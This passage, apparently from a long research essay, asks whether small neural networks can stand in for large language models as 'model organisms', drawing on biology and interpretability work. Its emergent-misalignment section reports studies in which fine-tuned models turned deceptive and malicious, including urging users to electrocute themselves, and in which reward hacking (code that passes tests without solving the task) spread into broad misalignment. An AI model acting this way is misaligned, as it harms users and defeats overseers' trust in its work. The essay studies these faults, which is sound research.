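
But models can give similar answers without sharing an ancestor. The tree placed Pythia close to OPT and one of the Falcon models, which come from other developers, and Yax and colleagues attribute this to similar training text. The method also puts every model at the tip of a branch, as if all the ancestors were extinct, even though one ancestor, Mistral 7B, is still available and was among the models tested. It can't show which of two models came first, because swapping them leaves $S$ unchanged.

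Ogawa and colleagues work out the direction of descent from the fact that fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probability to its training examples. Suppose model A learned from medical examples, and developers then fine-tuned it on legal ones to make model B. B fits the legal examples better than A does and still fits the medical ones about as well, which suggests that B descends from A. In 25 small family trees, this method identified the right parent for 74% of the models, compared with at most 17% by chance. The method requires knowing which tasks the developers might have used for fine-tuning.

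Developers can also merge two models by combining their weights. The merged model has two parents, so it doesn't fit into a tree of descent. Bacteria pose a similar problem because they exchange genes across lineages. Levy and Currie acknowledge that this makes it harder to project findings from one species of bacteria to another.

Trott calls for a "phylogeny" that would predict which pairs of models share mechanisms, and in which of the five ways. Existing trees instead record which model was derived from which, or which models give similar answers. They would come closer to what Trott wants if researchers showed that distance on the tree predicts differences in mechanism, as Yax and colleagues showed that it predicts benchmark scores.

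### The same task, learned separately

Unrelated networks may also develop similar mechanisms because they are trained on the same problem, as in homoplasy. TinyStories networks and large language models are both trained to predict the next word, so we might expect both to develop any mechanism that is very useful for this and easy to learn. Previous-token heads are a good candidate. The modular-addition network is trained on a different problem, and its trigonometric method may be useful only for that.

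Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, looked for shared mechanisms in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which use about 1 billion parameters for each token. One task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Xu disabled different types of attention head by replacing their output with its average, and recorded the change in accuracy in percentage points:

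| Heads disabled | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those attending to the previous token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Those attending to the repeated name | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Those attending to the correct name | +7 | −17 | −18 |

Each model depended most on a different type of head. OLMo and OLMoE were trained on very similar text and have much the same basic design, except that OLMoE uses only some of its parts for each token. Xu tested three more tasks, and no two of the twelve combinations of task and model shared the same main mechanism with a similar effect.

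Some of this variation may come from how researchers define a task. Xu reports that GPT-2 small preferred the correct name in only 57% of the sentences, while He and colleagues report an accuracy of at least 98.9% on their version of the task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares 32 variants of four tasks and shows that one model can use different mechanisms for variants of the same task. Two models may therefore appear to differ because the chosen sentences happen to trigger different mechanisms in them.

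Broader patterns seem to recur more reliably. *Beyond Patching* (2026) groups tasks by the components they use, and the groups were nearly identical in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. In both models, for example, tasks involving subject–verb agreement formed one group and tasks involving factual recall formed another. But the components that many tasks share were in early layers in GPT-2 and in middle to late layers in Pythia. This matches Trott's finding that position generalizes poorly from one model to another.

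One advantage of separate origins is that they make agreement between networks stronger evidence. In the early twentieth century, researchers found that feeding cholesterol to rabbits damaged their arteries. Others later found the same effect in several species, though not in rats or dogs. Parkkinen and Williamson argue that agreement among distantly related species is good evidence about humans, because inferences from each species are likely to go wrong in different ways. Similarly, if ten fine-tuned versions of one model share a mechanism, they may simply have inherited it. Finding the mechanism in ten networks trained separately on different text would provide much more independent evidence.

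Trott's 36 networks are only partly independent, since they share their text and basic design. Xu's three models are more varied, and all of them have previous-token heads. This gives more reason to expect such heads in larger models, but no more reason to expect that a larger model will use them as Pythia 1B does.

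## Animals and networks given a disorder on purpose

Most of the networks described so far learned roughly what their makers hoped. But in AI safety, "model organism" often means a network that researchers have deliberately trained to have a fault so that they can study the fault and test remedies. Medical researchers do much the same when they give mice a human disease. These networks are more like those mice than like fruit flies, which biologists use to study different questions.

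### Exemplars and surrogates

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jessica Bolker distinguished two uses of model organisms in 2009. An exemplar represents a wider group, as zebrafish do when biologists study them to learn how vertebrate embryos develop. A surrogate stands in for one target, as a rat does for a human patient in a drug test. The same species can serve as both in different studies.

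Athéa and Heck (2026) explain in *Evaluating the Validity of Model Organisms* that an exemplar shows the phenomenon itself, such as cell migration in a zebrafish. Animal models of human disease, by contrast, don't develop the disease spontaneously, so researchers have to induce some of its features. Huntington's disease, for example, comes from a mutation in the gene for the protein huntingtin. Neurons in one region of the brain die, and patients lose control of their movements. Researchers model the disease by introducing the mutation into mice.

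Morgan's flies were exemplars because they already had the chromosomes he wanted to understand. The modular-addition network is also an exemplar, since it learned to use trigonometry in training without anyone building it in. But a network with a planted fault is a surrogate for a model that might develop the fault by accident. It can't show how common the fault is, just as a mouse given the huntingtin mutation doesn't show that mice get Huntington's disease naturally.

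An exemplar is a good guide to its group if the group is uniform in the relevant respect. A surrogate can differ from its target in most ways, as long as it responds to the researchers' interventions as the target would. This can be harder to check in AI safety than in medicine. Doctors knew patients with Huntington's disease long before anyone made the mouse model, but safety researchers may build a surrogate for a fault that has not yet appeared by accident, so they have no naturally occurring case to compare it with.

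### Three tests for animal models of mental illness

Psychiatric researchers have thought hard about animal models of mental disorder, because animals can't report their symptoms. They usually judge these models by three criteria that the psychologist Paul Willner set out in the 1980s. *Evaluating the validity of animal models of mental disorder* (Van den Berg, 2022) explains the criteria with experiments on depression.

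Face validity means that the animal's symptoms resemble those of the human disorder. Martin Seligman gave dogs electric shocks that they couldn't escape. When the dogs later had a way out, they passively accepted the shocks. Willner noted that such animals share many symptoms with depressed people, but that this "learned helplessness" is also associated with other psychiatric disorders.

Construct validity means that the symptoms have similar causes. When Harry Harlow and his colleagues separated infant monkeys from their mothers, the infants first screeched and cried, then became inactive. Children in hospital had reacted similarly to separation. The cause was presumably the same in both species, but Willner noted that researchers disagree about how this childhood condition relates to depression in adults.

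Predictive validity means that treatments have the same effects in the animal as in patients. Several types of antidepressant reversed learned helplessness, but drugs known not to help depressed people did not. Both results are needed, because an animal that recovers under any treatment is useless for choosing a drug.

An animal can pass one test and fail another. *Encore*, a 2022 review of animal models of stress and depression, warns that similar causes don't imply similar symptoms, or the reverse. Researchers also have no agreed standard for passing. *Logical fallacies in animal model research* (2017) notes that the criteria vary from study to study, and that one later proposal lists nine.

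### Humanised mice

If researchers know how a surrogate differs from its target, they can sometimes remove the difference. To make a humanised mouse, they breed a mouse with a suppressed immune system, so that it won't reject foreign tissue, and give it human cells. They can then study human immune cells or a human tumour inside a living animal. Biologists have also humanised yeast, by giving it a human gene. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* describes a study of statins, which block an enzyme that both yeast and humans have. The study compared yeast carrying its own versions of the gene for that enzyme with yeast carrying the human version.

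Researchers can correct only for differences that somebody has noticed. Before the TGN1412 trial, nobody corrected for the difference between monkey and human immune cells that probably protected the monkeys.

AI researchers can also remove some differences between a model and the system it stands in for. Pythia was never trained to follow instructions, for example, but a researcher could add that training before using it as a surrogate for a chatbot. The difference in size is harder to remove, because adding enough parameters would mean the model was no longer small.

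### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to programming, although developers expect fine-tuning on a narrow task to change little besides how a model does that task. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) report in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated eradicating humanity.

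How often this happened depended on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, report that the rate was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked afterwards for showing interesting behaviour, but 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, wanted a version of the fault that was easier to study, so they trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports instead of code. The fault appeared in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, and in the strongest cases 40% of answers were misaligned. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o, but Schreiber and Goldstein use an outside estimate of 200 billion parameters, which is 400 times as many as in the smallest of these models.

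Turner and colleagues also needed to change very little. Their smallest intervention was a rank-1 adapter, which leaves a table of weights $W$ as it was and adds the product of one column of numbers $b$ and one row $a$, scaled by a constant $s$:

$$W' = W + s\,b\,a$$

A table with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns has 25 million weights, but the adapter has only 10,000 adjustable numbers, so the fault is much easier to trace.

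The researchers trained the models only on narrow bad advice, not to misbehave in general, just as Seligman shocked the dogs but didn't teach them to be passive. In this respect emergent misalignment also resembles an exemplar, because real networks trained on bad advice develop general malice, which surprised the people who discovered it.

### Does size matter?

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models of 4 billion to 671 billion parameters on insecure code, using two seeds, and compared them with versions trained on secure code. Only two models, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned with both seeds. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice made all 12 misaligned. The effect grew with model size, with a correlation of 0.67 for code and 0.90 for medical advice. But the test questions were partly about safety and harm, so a model that had learned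 to give reckless medical advice could do badly on them even if its misalignment hadn't spread very far.

Domingues and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving out questions on the subject of the training data. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured how often each model showed eight types of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. If $r$ is the rate before fine-tuning and $r'$ the rate afterwards, their score is

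$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

For example, a rise from 20% to 60% is half of the largest possible rise, so it scores 0.5. The table gives the averages, from the smallest model to the largest.

| Model | Parameters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 0.217 |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 0.236 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 0.220 |
| Ministral 3 | 14 billion | 0.565 |
| Qwen3.8 | 27 billion | 0.001 |
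| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 0.079 |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 0.197 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 0.306 |

The fault shows no clear trend with model size. This may not contradict Schreiber and Goldstein, whose correlation for code comes mostly from models above 200 billion parameters. Qwen3.8 showed little of the fault, possibly because its unusual architecture meant that the adapters changed the attention in only 16 of its 64 layers. A researcher who had chosen this model as the surrogate would have concluded that the fault hardly exists.

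### Are the symptoms similar?

Small models and GPT-4o both give harmful answers to unrelated questions after narrow fine-tuning, so the case broadly passes the first test, though it does less well in detail. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical scores on the original eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one type of behaviour, most often deception.

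Van den Berg describes a similar experience in psychiatry. In the mid-twentieth century some researchers wanted an animal that reproduced a whole syndrome from the diagnostic manual, but by the 2000s many had decided to model components of a disorder instead, such as a problem with working memory. Domingues and colleagues have in effect modeled components of emergent misalignment. A surrogate could be good for studying deception and poor for studying discrimination, and a single rate would hide the difference.

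Some apparent symptoms may just be damage. Ministral 3, the worst affected model, also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of ability. A less competent model gives more false answers whether or not it has become malicious. Similarly, a monkey may be inactive because it has a fever rather than because of the induced disorder.

### Are the causes similar?

The second test has two parts, because a disorder has a mechanism inside the patient and something that sets it off.

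Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the mechanism in GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features. They compared the features before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, picked the 1,000 out of 2.1 million that had increased most, and tested the effect of strengthening each one. They found ten that strongly controlled the fault, the most effective being a "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed the fault in the fine-tuned versions. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* adds that some other features seem to protect against the fault.

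A small model's activations have different dimensions, so researchers can't simply look up the same feature in it. They can look for a direction that serves the same function, which is the functional correspondence Trott considers necessary. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues, a group that overlaps with Turner's, reported that models fine-tuned on different bad data had very similar misalignment directions.

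Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that this depends on the data. In a version of OLMo with 32 billion parameters, the directions for medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. For medical advice and insecure code the figure was −0.04. Li and colleagues then tried removing directions from the model trained on bad medical advice:

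| Direction removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.48% |
| The medical model's own | 1.30% |
| The insecure-code model's | 15.28% |

So two copies of one model can have similar symptoms for different internal reasons, and a remedy for one can make the other worse. If the mechanism varies this much between copies of one model, we have little reason to assume that a small model shares GPT-4o's mechanism.

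Li and colleagues also doubt that the fine-tuned models have simply taken on an evil persona. These models behaved worse the more a question resembled their training data, as measured by activations before fine-tuning. The average correlation between distance from the training data and misbehaviour was −0.73. Models merely instructed to be evil showed no consistent pattern. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise predicted alignment scores from activations recorded before fine-tuning. These results make "the model turned evil" a poor description of the disorder, but they don't refute Wang and colleagues, because questions close to the training data might activate the persona feature more strongly.

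Few developers would fine-tune a model on thousands of deliberately bad answers, so Wang and colleagues tried more natural causes of broad misalignment. One was reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating, for example by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Reward hacking on real coding tasks increased deception but did not cause broad misalignment. Ordinary data written by people caused broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

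MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found broad misalignment after reward hacking in real training environments at Anthropic. This is much closer to an accident, though they had first given the model information about ways to cheat. On this evidence, the fault can arise without anyone training a model on malicious answers. But the usual surrogates have an artificially strong cause, like animals given a far larger dose of a poison than any person would receive.

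### Do the same treatments work?

Wang and colleagues made GPT-4o misaligned by fine-tuning it on insecure code, then removed the misalignment completely with about 200 harmless examples.

A small surrogate seemed to respond even better, but largely because of a difference in the length of its training answers. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, used Turner's method on a model with 14 billion parameters, training it on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. As few as 40 safe examples sharply reduced misalignment, and the second round of risky advice didn't bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the rapid improvement largely disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again. They also couldn't consistently reproduce a sudden change in the adapter's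 direction that Turner and colleagues had linked to the onset of misalignment.

Another treatment is to stop training early. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. In five of the seven training runs that produced broad misalignment, stopping in time avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. Stopping early never worked as well for medical advice. OpenAI's service doesn't let customers stop at an intermediate version of GPT-4o, so they trained it with a much lower learning rate, which removed about 76% of the misalignment.

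These results are useful to developers, but they provide little evidence about whether small models predict what will work in large ones. The smallest model in the seven runs had 30 billion parameters. Models smaller than that never developed the fault from insecure code, so there was nothing to treat. A test of predictive validity would take some treatments that work in a large model and some that fail, and check whether the same ones work and fail in a small model. The animal model of learned helplessness passed this kind of test with antidepressants and ineffective drugs.

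### What being a real network contributes

| Test | Small models with emergent misalignment | Contribution of being a real network |
|---|---|---|
| Similar symptoms | Pass in outline, but the mix of behaviours varies | Small, except that symptoms can appear which nobody planted |
| Similar causes | Partial pass: similar training, but the mechanism varies and the trigger is usually artificial | Large, because training acts on mechanisms that nobody had to specify |
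| Same response to treatment | Mostly untested | A treatment can fail or backfire in ways its inventors did not expect |

A program that printed villainous sentences from a list would have similar symptoms without being a neural network. Using a real network matters much more for studying causes, because a trained network, like a mouse with a working liver, includes causes that nobody thought to put in. Athéa and Heck call this advantage of living organisms essential but not sufficient, since researchers who overlook a variable will leave it out of their interpretation even if it is causing the result. The length of the safe answers was such a variable. It affected Rao and colleagues' model from the start because the model was actually trained on those answers, but its effect looked like a cure until they measured the length.

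## Which findings from small networks held in large ones

Researchers discovered emergent misalignment in a large model and then reproduced it in small ones. If the argument about toy networks is right, findings should also carry over from small networks to large models. Researchers have checked this for several well-known findings, including superposition, a mechanism called the induction head, and the trigonometric method of modular addition.

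For each one, it matters whether people's confidence about large models came from the small network or only from examining the large models.

### Two predictions about language models

The superposition network stores more sparse features than it has hidden numbers by letting their directions overlap. This led researchers to expect two things of language models:

- A language model represents more features than it has dimensions.
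- Many of its neurons respond to unrelated things, because the model has packed several features into each of them.

Neurons can be polysemantic (respond to unrelated things) without superposition. The LessWrong essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* makes this point in response to readers who treated the two as one claim, as people often do. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two unrelated features. One feature raises both neurons, and the other raises the first neuron and lowers the second. The first neuron responds to both features, so it is polysemantic. But the features' directions, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are at right angles, so the features do not interfere and there is no superposition.

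Early support for the first prediction came from dictionary learning, which uses sparse autoencoders to find features. In 2023 researchers at Anthropic applied it to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and extracted thousands of features, many of them much easier to describe than the neurons. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial product, including one that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge.

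Many researchers took this as confirmation, but whoever trains a sparse autoencoder chooses how many features it will look for, so a long list of features doesn't show that the model itself has that many. The lists were also incomplete. Bushnaq (2024) pointed out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that when a model's activations were replaced with an autoencoder's reconstruction of them, the model usually predicted text only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Most papers reported the damage as an increase in loss, which made it look smaller because the same increase is worse when the loss starts lower. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0, for example, is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0.

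### A prediction with a number in it

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used almost the same toy network to make a more exact prediction in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. The loss of language models falls in a regular way as the models grow, and nobody is sure why. Liu and colleagues suspected that overlap between features was part of the reason.

They gave the toy network up to 10,240 features, some much more common than others, as words are in English. They then varied $m$, the size of its hidden layer, and used weight decay to control the amount of superposition. Ordinary weight decay made the network drop its rarer features. A reversed version, which pushed the length of every feature's vector towards 1, made the network keep them all.

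When the network dropped features, most of the loss came from those features, so the benefit of a larger $m$ depended on how common they were. When it kept all the features, the loss came from overlap between them and was proportional to $1/m$ for a wide range of feature frequencies.

Geometry explains the second result. If $\nu$ directions share $m$ dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by

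$$\kappa = \sqrt{\frac{\nu - m}{m(\nu - 1)}}$$

where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. When $\nu$ is much larger than $m$, this is close to $\sqrt{1/m}$. The loss from interference depends on the square of the overlap, which is about $1/m$. GPT-2 small, for example, has 50,257 tokens and 768 dimensions. If each token has its own direction, $\kappa$ is about 0.036, which corresponds to an angle of 88 degrees. Doubling the dimensions would cut $\kappa^2$ from 0.00128 to 0.00063.

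Liu and colleagues tested the prediction on four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They counted each token as a feature and took its direction from the model's output layer, which gives every possible next token a score. The average squared overlap was roughly proportional to $1/m$. They also separated the part of the loss that shrinks with width from the part that doesn't:

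$$L = \frac{C}{m^{\alpha_m}} + L_0$$

The toy network predicted an exponent $\alpha_m$ of 1, and the fitted value was 0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for Chinchilla, a family of DeepMind models, implied 0.88 ± 0.06. With an exponent of 0.91, doubling the width removes 47% of the width-dependent part of the loss, compared with the predicted 50%.

This is a good result for a network with no attention and no text in its training data. The prediction could easily have failed. Given how token frequencies fall off in real text, the toy network would predict a much slower decline in loss if language models dropped their rarer features.

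The evidence on overlap is weaker than the evidence on loss. A language model has tens of thousands of tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions, so if tokens count as features, there must be more features than dimensions. Random directions in $m$ dimensions also have an average squared overlap of $1/m$, so even an untrained output layer would show the predicted pattern. And most interpretability researchers care about features such as whether a passage refers to Martin Luther King, not about tokens.

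The fit to the loss has other possible explanations too. Liu and colleagues mention an earlier toy model, in which many parameters perform the same function with some noise, that also makes loss inversely proportional to width, though they think it applies mainly to networks with more parameters than they need. Their toy network also leaves out the loss from processing text in the transformer's layers, so they have to assume this loss shrinks at a similar rate. They expect it to become important above 70 billion parameters, where developers have mostly made models deeper instead of wider.

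Researchers learned from the toy network which quantity to measure and roughly what value to expect, but their confidence that language models follow the pattern comes from measuring the language models themselves. The lower limit on overlap holds in models of any size because it is a theorem about vectors in general.

### The neuron for cats and cars

The second prediction has held up less well. Its best-known example came from the image classifier InceptionV1, where one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata, then at OpenAI, also found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the network packed the car feature into these neurons in a form that later neurons could recover. The toy network later showed how training could produce this kind of packing.

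Cammarata withdrew that interpretation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026. No later neuron uses the combination of dog neurons to recover the car. Cammarata never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no other published example. The cat-and-car neuron may also have a simple explanation. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of the essay and the reactions to it, the neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share.

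InceptionV1's last layer had seemed especially hard to interpret, and almost none of its neurons made sense. Cammarata now attributes this to the network's architecture, along with weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, without changes to the network's size or training data, 99% to 100% of the layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

Cammarata also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. People could interpret their neurons at every size, but what the neurons detected changed. A small version might have one neuron for cars, while a larger one had separate neurons for different kinds of car. Someone who had studied only the small version could have predicted that a large one's neurons would be interpretable, but not what they would respond to.

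### Neurons in language models

In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found that only about 1.7% of neurons in a language model were interpretable, even by its most generous measure. But Cammarata and colleagues now estimate that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, have one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. They estimate that about 7% have two related functions, and they don't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

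Better tools and newer models explain part of the change, but the figure also depends on what counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Another neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata considers this ordinary growth from one idea to a related one, but under a stricter definition it might count as two jobs. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns against relying on the exact percentage.

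Other researchers were less impressed. According to the same news summary, Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda, who led the analysis of the modular-addition network, found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture.

A more specific test came from Anthropic a month later, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026). Shone and Dunlap examined what each neuron contributes to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters fires for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for a question about the fourth Gospel, whose author is John. The subjects are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the answer "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated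 concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

The earlier observation that neurons fire for unrelated inputs can therefore be correct, even if the conclusion people drew from it was wrong. Researchers had mostly described neurons by the text that activates them, and such a description of the "John" neuron did not mention the name.

Several other results suggest that neurons are useful units to study. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as features from sparse autoencoders. Goodfire's Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. A second model given one of these descriptions could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and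 colleagues still accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

### Which of the two claims is in dispute?

The new work disputes both the claim that single neurons mix unrelated concepts and the use of superposition to explain why they seem to. A model can still have more features than dimensions. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Her reasons include that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference and that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do.

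The dimensions of the Llama model show why. It has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 in all, but its residual stream has only 4,096 dimensions, so there are 112 neurons for every dimension. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation. If most neurons each add one concept, the directions of these concepts have to overlap, unless a great many neurons add the same concept.

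This fits the design of the original toy network well. Its hidden numbers have no ReLU and only carry features from the input to the output, so they resemble a residual stream more than a layer of neurons. Elhage and colleagues also trained a variant with a ReLU on the hidden numbers and found that some of its neurons responded to several features, but they showed only a few selected networks of this type.

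The projection therefore seems to have worked for the part of a language model that the toy network resembled. Knowing only that both are neural networks would not have been enough to identify that part.

### Shares and numbers

Tigges and colleagues measured how much Qwen3.6-35B-A3B depends on its weakly active neurons. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of the model's groups of neurons, called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts, the loss rose by only 2.9%.

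In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) objected that this came from a single model and repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The test measured how many neurons had to stay active per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. The table shows the results for models without mixture-of-experts layers, from the smallest to the largest in each family.

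| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The number of neurons needed rises with size in every family, but the share falls. In Gemma 3 the share drops from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, which has 36 times as many neurons. A researcher who had studied only the smallest model might have predicted about 505,000 neurons per token for the largest by assuming a constant share, which is too high, or 14,000 by assuming a constant number, which is far too low. One model would have given no basis for choosing between these predictions, but a few models of intermediate size would have revealed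 the trend.

Part of Goodfire's result may also depend on the type of model. Tigges and colleagues left one always-active expert untouched. When inneratom-ai included that expert's neurons in the count, the share of active neurons kept under Goodfire's rule rose from 7.8% to about 18%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. Inneratom-ai has not yet checked whether this applies to Goodfire's model.

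The disagreement is partly about what "clean" means. Even if each neuron in a model has a single function, the model may use 286,000 of them on every token, and understanding each one separately would not make their combined effect easy to follow.

### Induction heads

An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated sequence. If a text has mentioned Ada Lovelace and the word "Ada" comes up again, an induction head makes "Lovelace" more likely. Researchers at Anthropic described these heads in the 2021 paper *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which studied transformers with at most two layers of attention and no neurons.

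The mechanism needs two heads in different layers:

1. A previous-token head in the first layer adds to each position a record of the token before it. The position of "Lovelace" then contains the information that "Ada" came just before.
2. When the network reaches the second "Ada", the induction head in the next layer searches for a position that has "Ada" on record as the previous token. It finds "Lovelace" and raises the probability of that word.

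A standard one-layer transformer can't form an induction head, because an induction head uses the output of another head in an earlier layer. Induction heads work whatever words the text contains, even on a random sequence of tokens. They are also clearly useful for predicting text, so researchers had a reason to expect them in large models that didn't depend on the two-layer network being a neural network too.

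Olsson and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, looked for induction heads in larger models. They also measured in-context learning, the ability of language models to predict later parts of a text better than earlier ones because they have more preceding text to use. To do this, they compared the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th. They followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. In those with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly early in training, just as induction heads formed.

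"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" proposes that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size, but acknowledges that the evidence is weaker for large models. In small networks without neurons, removing the heads reduced in-context learning. In larger models, the only evidence for the heads' importance was that they formed at about the same time as in-context learning improved. Researchers observed induction heads directly in large models, but the claim about their importance there rests partly on extrapolation from the small networks.

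*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) tested that claim by removing heads from 12 language models with up to about 7 billion parameters. The paper compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose activations represent the task that a set of examples illustrates. For instance, if a prompt lists several words with their opposites, these heads represent something like "give the opposite". The models' ability to learn a task from a few examples depended mainly on the function vector heads, especially in the larger models. Many function vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training.

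The two studies used different measures. A head that copies repeated names could lower the loss on the 500th token of a novel without helping a model work out that it should give opposites. Yin and Steinhardt's results limit what the claim implies about the kind of in-context learning most users care about, but they don't refute it for Olsson's measure.

The mechanism recurs in large models, but it may matter less there. Evidence on previous-token heads, which supply the first half of the mechanism, also suggests this. They appeared at predictable times in the Pythia networks that Trott studied, but in Xu's test with names, disabling them ruined one model's performance and slightly improved another's. A head that copies is bound to look important in a two-layer network, which has few ways of using earlier text, but a larger network can develop others.

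Induction heads are the case where small networks added most to people's confidence, because those were the only networks in which researchers had shown what the heads cause. Later tests on larger models also changed this conclusion more than any other.

### How language models add

The modular-addition network represents numbers as points on circles and adds their angles. If this finding held in language models, they would also represent numbers with sines and cosines. There were good reasons to doubt that it would, since language models learn arithmetic from text and mostly need ordinary addition, which doesn't wrap around as modular addition does.

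Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined three language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters: GPT-J, a version of Pythia and a version of Llama 3.1. They found that the models represent a number $a$ as a point on a generalised helix, which combines circles with a straight line:

$$\left[\,a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\,\right] \quad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

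The first entry gives the size of the number, and each period $T$ adds a circle. On the circle with period 10, 36 is six tenths of the way round and 59 is nine tenths. These angles add up to one and a half turns, which ends at 5, the last digit of the sum, 95. On the circle with period 100, the two angles add up to 95 hundredths of a turn. The first entry is needed to tell 95 from 195, because they have the same position on every circle.

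Kantamneni and Tegmark altered the activations to check that the models use this representation when they add. They concluded that the models turn the helices for the two numbers into the helix for their sum, a version of the Clock algorithm from modular addition. They could not work out exactly how the models carry out that step, which distinguishes the Clock from the Pizza in small networks. The evidence that small and large networks share a representation is therefore stronger than the evidence that they share an algorithm.

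The details also differ, and the training data can explain why. The modular-addition network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five frequencies that have no special meaning outside its loop of 113 numbers. The language models use periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, which suit numbers written in decimal digits. A researcher could have predicted from the small network that language models would use circles, but would have had to consider how people write numbers to predict the periods.

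*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, added 36 and 59. The model used two paths at the same time. One estimated the size of the answer, and the other worked out the last digit using features that act like entries in an addition table, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. The model then combined the two results to get 95.

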